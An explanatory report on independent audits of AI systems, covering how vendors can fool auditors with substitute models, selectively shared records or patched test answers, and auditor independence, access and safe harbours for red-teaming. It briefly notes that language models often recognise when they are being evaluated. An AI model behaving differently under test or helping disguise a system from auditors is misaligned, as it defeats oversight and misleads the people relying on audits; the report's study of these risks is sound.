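Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice. They contrast this with an audit of human recruiters, who could hide their prejudices while someone was watching. But the guarantee holds only if the company connects the auditor to the system its customers use. Cen and Alur later list protection against manipulation as an unsolved problem.

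A company can make its product look better in an audit than it is. The seller of a CV tool could give the auditor's account a more cautious version of the model. If it knew the test questions, it could correct the tool's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. It could also choose which records to share. Suppose the tool selected 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 120 of 800 women (15%), an impact ratio of 0.75. If the seller left out 160 of the rejected women, the women's selection rate would rise to 18.75% and the ratio to 0.94.

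The model may also behave differently when tested, even if the company is honest. Research that Goyal and colleagues cite found that language models often recognise when someone is evaluating them.

The best access for detecting a deception depends on how the company deceived the auditor. An auditor who suspects the company provided a special version for the audit can open an ordinary customer account without telling the company and ask the same questions. The auditor would need to check any differences carefully, because customers may use different settings and some models give varying answers. To detect missing records, the auditor could compare the data with the system's own logs or with the employers' files.

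White-box access helps against some of these tricks. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, the hidden layers helped reveal that a response belonged to a different person. A dishonest developer would also find it harder to fake many layers of activations than to change one answer. But if the developer supplied a complete and consistent substitute model, the activations would match the answers, and the auditor could study the wrong model without realizing it.

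To rule that out, the auditor has to verify that the audited model is the one in use. On the company's premises, an auditor could compare a digital fingerprint of the audited model's file with that of the file on the servers that customers use. Deployment records and interviews with engineers could show whether the company changed the model after the audit.

### Can companies give deeper access safely?

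Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an auditor who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters may learn how to get past them, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A dishonest auditor could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Training data and hiring records can contain personal information about people who never agreed to an audit.

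Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train competing models on the answers. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. Companies already accept some of these risks from paying customers, so an auditor's access should be judged by the extra risk it adds.

**Secure review on site** gives an auditor the most flexibility. The company can provide machines that hold the full model, check the auditors' backgrounds and stop them from taking files away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 expert inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. But on-site work is expensive, and auditors can still remember what they saw. Casper and colleagues doubt that, without legal support, companies could hold outsiders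 to protective rules as firmly as they hold employees, but argue that employees may be the greater risk because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

**Structured interfaces** let auditors run their own programs on the model remotely without receiving its weights. In one proposed version, the auditor develops the program on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs it on the real model and data.

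The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to return. A small subset of the weights may reveal little of value, while certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues call the design of such interfaces an open research problem, and suggest a process for settling disputes when a company thinks a request goes too far. The company also still controls the computer that produces the answers, so the risk of manipulation remains.

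**Encrypted and protected computation** could reduce how much the auditor and the company need to trust each other. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run the auditor's tests on the company's model without showing either side the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it correctly computed a result with a particular model, without revealing the model. If the company also proved that its customers' answers came from the same model, it could not secretly switch models after the audit.

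These methods are not yet practical for most large audits. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that the methods would probably need to handle large calculations more efficiently and be easier to operate before companies could rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for example, still required everyone involved to be online at the same time. Even a perfect proof would show only that the company had run the agreed test correctly, so the auditor would still have to choose a good test.

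All three approaches take staff time. Engineers have to set up the access and security staff have to supervise it, often just before a release, when both are busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. A frontier developer can spare the staff more easily than a small seller of hiring software can. But for an audit of selection rates, the small seller may only need to provide a test account and a complete set of records.

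## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the company be relied on?

Studies of other industries show that auditors tend to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them, though they can still do honest and skilled work. In financial auditing and medical devices, the company usually still chooses and pays the auditor, and legislators have tried to limit the damage by having the auditors supervised. AI auditors have little such supervision, so their reliability depends heavily on the terms each one accepts.

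The word "independent" often runs four things together:

- **Financial independence** means that the auditor does not rely on the company for income and owns no stake in it.
- **Freedom to choose the questions** means that the company cannot keep an awkward subject out of the audit.
- **Freedom to publish** means that the company cannot suppress or rewrite the findings.
- **Competence** means that the auditor has the skills to find the fault and recognise it.

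METR took no payment for its six days at OpenAI and had the skills to analyse AI agents. But its agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards from the review, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. A campaign group that tested a CV-screening tool without the seller's help could choose its own questions and publish whatever it liked. But without a statistician, it might mistake a gap that arose by chance among 100 applicants for discrimination.

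### What happens when companies pick their auditors

Raji and colleagues collected evidence from industries with longer experience of audits. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. Car owners who can choose where to have their cars' emissions tested favour lenient stations and are less likely to return to one that fails them. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services also passed more cars that should have failed.

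An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were also more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Forcing companies to change auditors may not help, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works, and studies of rotation have had mixed results.

None of these studies involved AI, but two audits of hiring software show similar pressures. HireVue controlled the scope of ORCAA's audit, which covered the documentation for just one of its candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Readers of the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, helped its auditors frame their questions in what they called a "cooperative audit".

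Critics call a narrow audit "audit washing" when it lends credibility to a system it did not test. An employer who hears that outsiders have audited HireVue may assume that the auditors checked every assessment the company sells. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. At the time, it was facing legal action over how it had obtained its photographs of faces, an issue no accuracy test could have addressed.

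*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, recommended compulsory disclosure of the key parts of audit findings so that other experts could review them. That would make audit washing harder, because readers could see what the auditor had left out.

### The proposals of 2022 and what became of them

Raji and colleagues argued that requiring audits would achieve little without institutions to support the auditors. Several of their proposals have since become law in part:

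| Proposal | Purpose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of auditors | Set minimum standards of training and conduct | Partly adopted: EU notified bodies need official approval, but Illinois will not require accreditation |
| National incident system | Let outsiders report harm, so that auditors know where to look | Partly adopted: some companies must report serious incidents under EU, Californian and, from 2027, Illinois law |
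| Audit oversight board | Set rules for auditors, inspect their work and discipline them | Brundage and colleagues were still calling for one in January 2026; EU notifying authorities supervise notified bodies |
| Protected access | Give vetted auditors the data and systems they need | Partly adopted: the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and, from 2028, Illinois law |
| Register of audit results | Stop companies from hiding bad results | Partly adopted: companies publish redacted reports under the Digital Services Act and will do so in Illinois |

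Unlike the original idea, the new incident rules rely mainly on companies to report their own failures. Raji and colleagues wanted other people to be able to file complaints, and found good evidence that this helps. For example, complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections. But people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods complain less about some problems, so a regulator that only counted complaints would overlook some of their problems.

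On access, they pointed to the US government's facial recognition tests, in which companies run their models through an interface built for the purpose, so testers get results without the companies handing over their models. They also wanted law firms, journalists and public interest groups to qualify as auditors, whereas the Digital Services Act reserves non-public data for vetted researchers.

### What Article 31 and ISO/IEC 42006 require

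Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system (consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 31*). The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. The Illinois law contains no express ban of this kind.

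Article 31 also requires a notified body to always have enough staff with experience of the relevant AI systems and data, and enough in-house expertise to judge any work it subcontracts. It must have liability insurance unless the state accepts liability.

However, the article does not stop a provider from choosing and paying the body, or require the provider to change bodies after a few years. The body's staff must keep what they learn secret from everyone except the notifying authority, unless a law requires disclosure. A body that found a serious fault could therefore refuse a certificate, but could not normally warn the public.

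ISO/IEC 42006 applies to a different kind of auditor, the bodies that certify companies under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Companies can seek this certification for their AI "management system", meaning the policies and procedures by which they govern their use of AI. According to ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for these certifiers to an older standard for certifiers of management systems in general. IEC (2025), its co-publisher, gives the aim as competence, consistency and reliability. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) says the standard deals specifically with the competence of certifiers' staff because this certification market is new.

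The main gap is that the certificate covers the company's procedures and not its products. The seller of a CV tool could follow a well-run process for bias testing and still sell a tool that marks down women. If it displayed the certificate beside the tool, an employer could easily think the certifier had checked the tool itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that ISO/IEC 42006 regulates the certifier's impartiality but does not address whether the certifier relies on the same AI as the company, or whether the company could have altered the evidence.

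### Independence when the auditor uses AI

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to read records and test systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, published in September 2026, therefore grades three kinds of independence from 0 to 3:

- **Principal (*P*)**: who controls and pays the auditor.
- **Substrate (*S*)**: how far the auditor's AI shares a model, tools or safeguards with the AI under audit.
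- **Evidence (*E*)**: who could have altered the records without the auditor noticing.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores, min(*P*, *S*, *E*). An audit by a regulator-appointed auditor scores 3 for *P*. If that auditor runs the company's own model and relies on the system's output about itself, the audit scores 0 for both *S* and *E*, and so 0 overall.

Shared models matter because they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the audited system and the auditor's AI each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. Then:

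Pr(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If *p*, the chance that each AI misses the fault, is 10% and the misses are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time. With a correlation of 1, both miss it 10% of the time, and the auditor's AI catches no additional faults. Using AI from different companies helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent opinions.

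The same model also compares types of audit by the share of faults each finds and reports, for the kind of fault it is worst at catching. That share was 8.9% for an outside firm using the company's own AI model family, even with tamper-evident records, and 51.6% for an in-house team with different AI and stronger records.

These percentages are calculated from assumed values, not measured in real audits. One assumption is that the in-house team would report 60% of the faults it found. If managers suppressed nine findings in ten, the team's score would fall to about 8.6% and its advantage would disappear. The comparison therefore gives good reason to use different AI but little reason to trust in-house auditors.

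METR's investigation at OpenAI shows why the extra grades are useful. METR was a separate organisation, but it would score low on both evidence and substrate because it relied on OpenAI's transcripts and an OpenAI model. The protocol is less convincing on the AI Act. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies 3 for *P*, a grade they reserve for auditors that a third party appoints and pays. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, so 2 would fit better.

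### Who has the people and the equipment?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

Strict independence rules are hard to apply in such a small field. Many of the experts own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other shareholders join the audit team if they disclosed their holdings. In other professions, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An audit firm that specializes in frontier AI has so few possible clients that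 it might struggle to stay below that limit.

Adan and colleagues studied whether evaluators can run and repeat their own tests. For twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, they asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access. Only two projects reached "high" independence: a study by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, and SAfriSenti, a project at two South African universities. Both controlled their design and their resources.

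Projects that controlled only the design never scored above "partial". The research community Masakhane, for example, designed the Uhura tests but relied on free credits from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it was testing. These scores partly reflect how Adan and colleagues define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. But the dependence is also a practical problem, because a provider can stop the next evaluation by withdrawing the credits.

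The equipment can be inexpensive. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of grant-funded processing on advanced chips, and SAfriSenti had no outside funding. But both studies addressed narrow questions, and none of the twelve projects had access to a commercial model before its release or to such a model's internals.

Neither Canada nor Kenya had a documented role in running models in the three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, so national wealth does not fully explain who runs the tests. In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could judge answers in Kiswahili, but the institutes leading the exercise controlled the scoring tools.

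### Auditors whom nobody invited

Uninvited auditors have the most freedom to choose their questions, but companies can block their access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the accounts of an artist investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and the lost subscriptions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

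These cases came from the authors' own experience and conversations with colleagues, so they do not show how common suspensions are. They may understate the problem, because researchers who were too worried to start had nothing to report.

Researchers also risk lawsuits. US law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or bypass technical protections on copyrighted work. OpenAI argued in court that the New York Times had in effect hacked its model when the newspaper tested it for a copyright case. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had been investigating it.

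Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a "legal safe harbour", a company would not sue anyone who tested its system in good faith and followed its published rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a "technical safe harbour", the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also let researchers appeal, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers so that the company could not favour sympathetic ones.

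The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not get protection just by claiming to be researchers, because it would cover only people who could later show that they had kept to the rules. It would not cover crimes, so someone who deliberately generated illegal images to test a model could still face prosecution.

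OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but the limits of that protection remained unclear. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on generative AI. It attributed researchers' difficulties mainly to the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change. The EU's Code of Practice protects only researchers the developer selects. Brundage and colleagues still recommended a safe harbour in January 2026 and noted that developers could offer most of it by contract, without legislation.

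### Enron, breast implants and the case for supervised auditors

The American energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Andersen feared losing a lucrative client, and Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. In response, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a public board, the PCAOB, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The act also made audit firms rotate the partner in charge of each client's audit.

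Companies still pay their auditors under this system, but supervision seems to have helped. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors subject to the board's inspections did better work than auditors it could not inspect. Another study found that the inspections drove weaker audit firms out of the market. The board also gives audit firms a reason to improve by not publishing certain defects if they correct them within 12 months.

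Medical device certification is a closer parallel to the AI Act because it also uses notified bodies. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested.

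The Court held that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not mention surprise visits, so a provider of biometric software could have time to prepare for each audit.

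Defenders of paid auditors can argue that these failures call for better supervision, and that companies would have to share their secrets with somebody anyway. An auditor that may lose its licence or have to compensate victims has a reason to resist its client. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent, but only in 2021, more than a decade after the scandal broke.

Liability may also work less well for small AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that these auditors could refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one mistake might bankrupt them. Protecting them from lawsuits would reduce that fear but could leave victims with nobody to sue. Supervision has limits too. Brundage and colleagues describe financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as "rubber stamping", even though the PCAOB had existed for years by then.

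For AI, even basic rules on auditor independence are often missing. Desai points out that the White House accord does not define an independent auditor, and X was free under the Digital Services Act to replace the auditor that had criticised it. Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying auditors, such as fees from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, and asked for progress by the end of 2026. The EU has taken a step in this direction for a few systems, mostly biometric, by having the Commission assign the notified body, though the company still pays.
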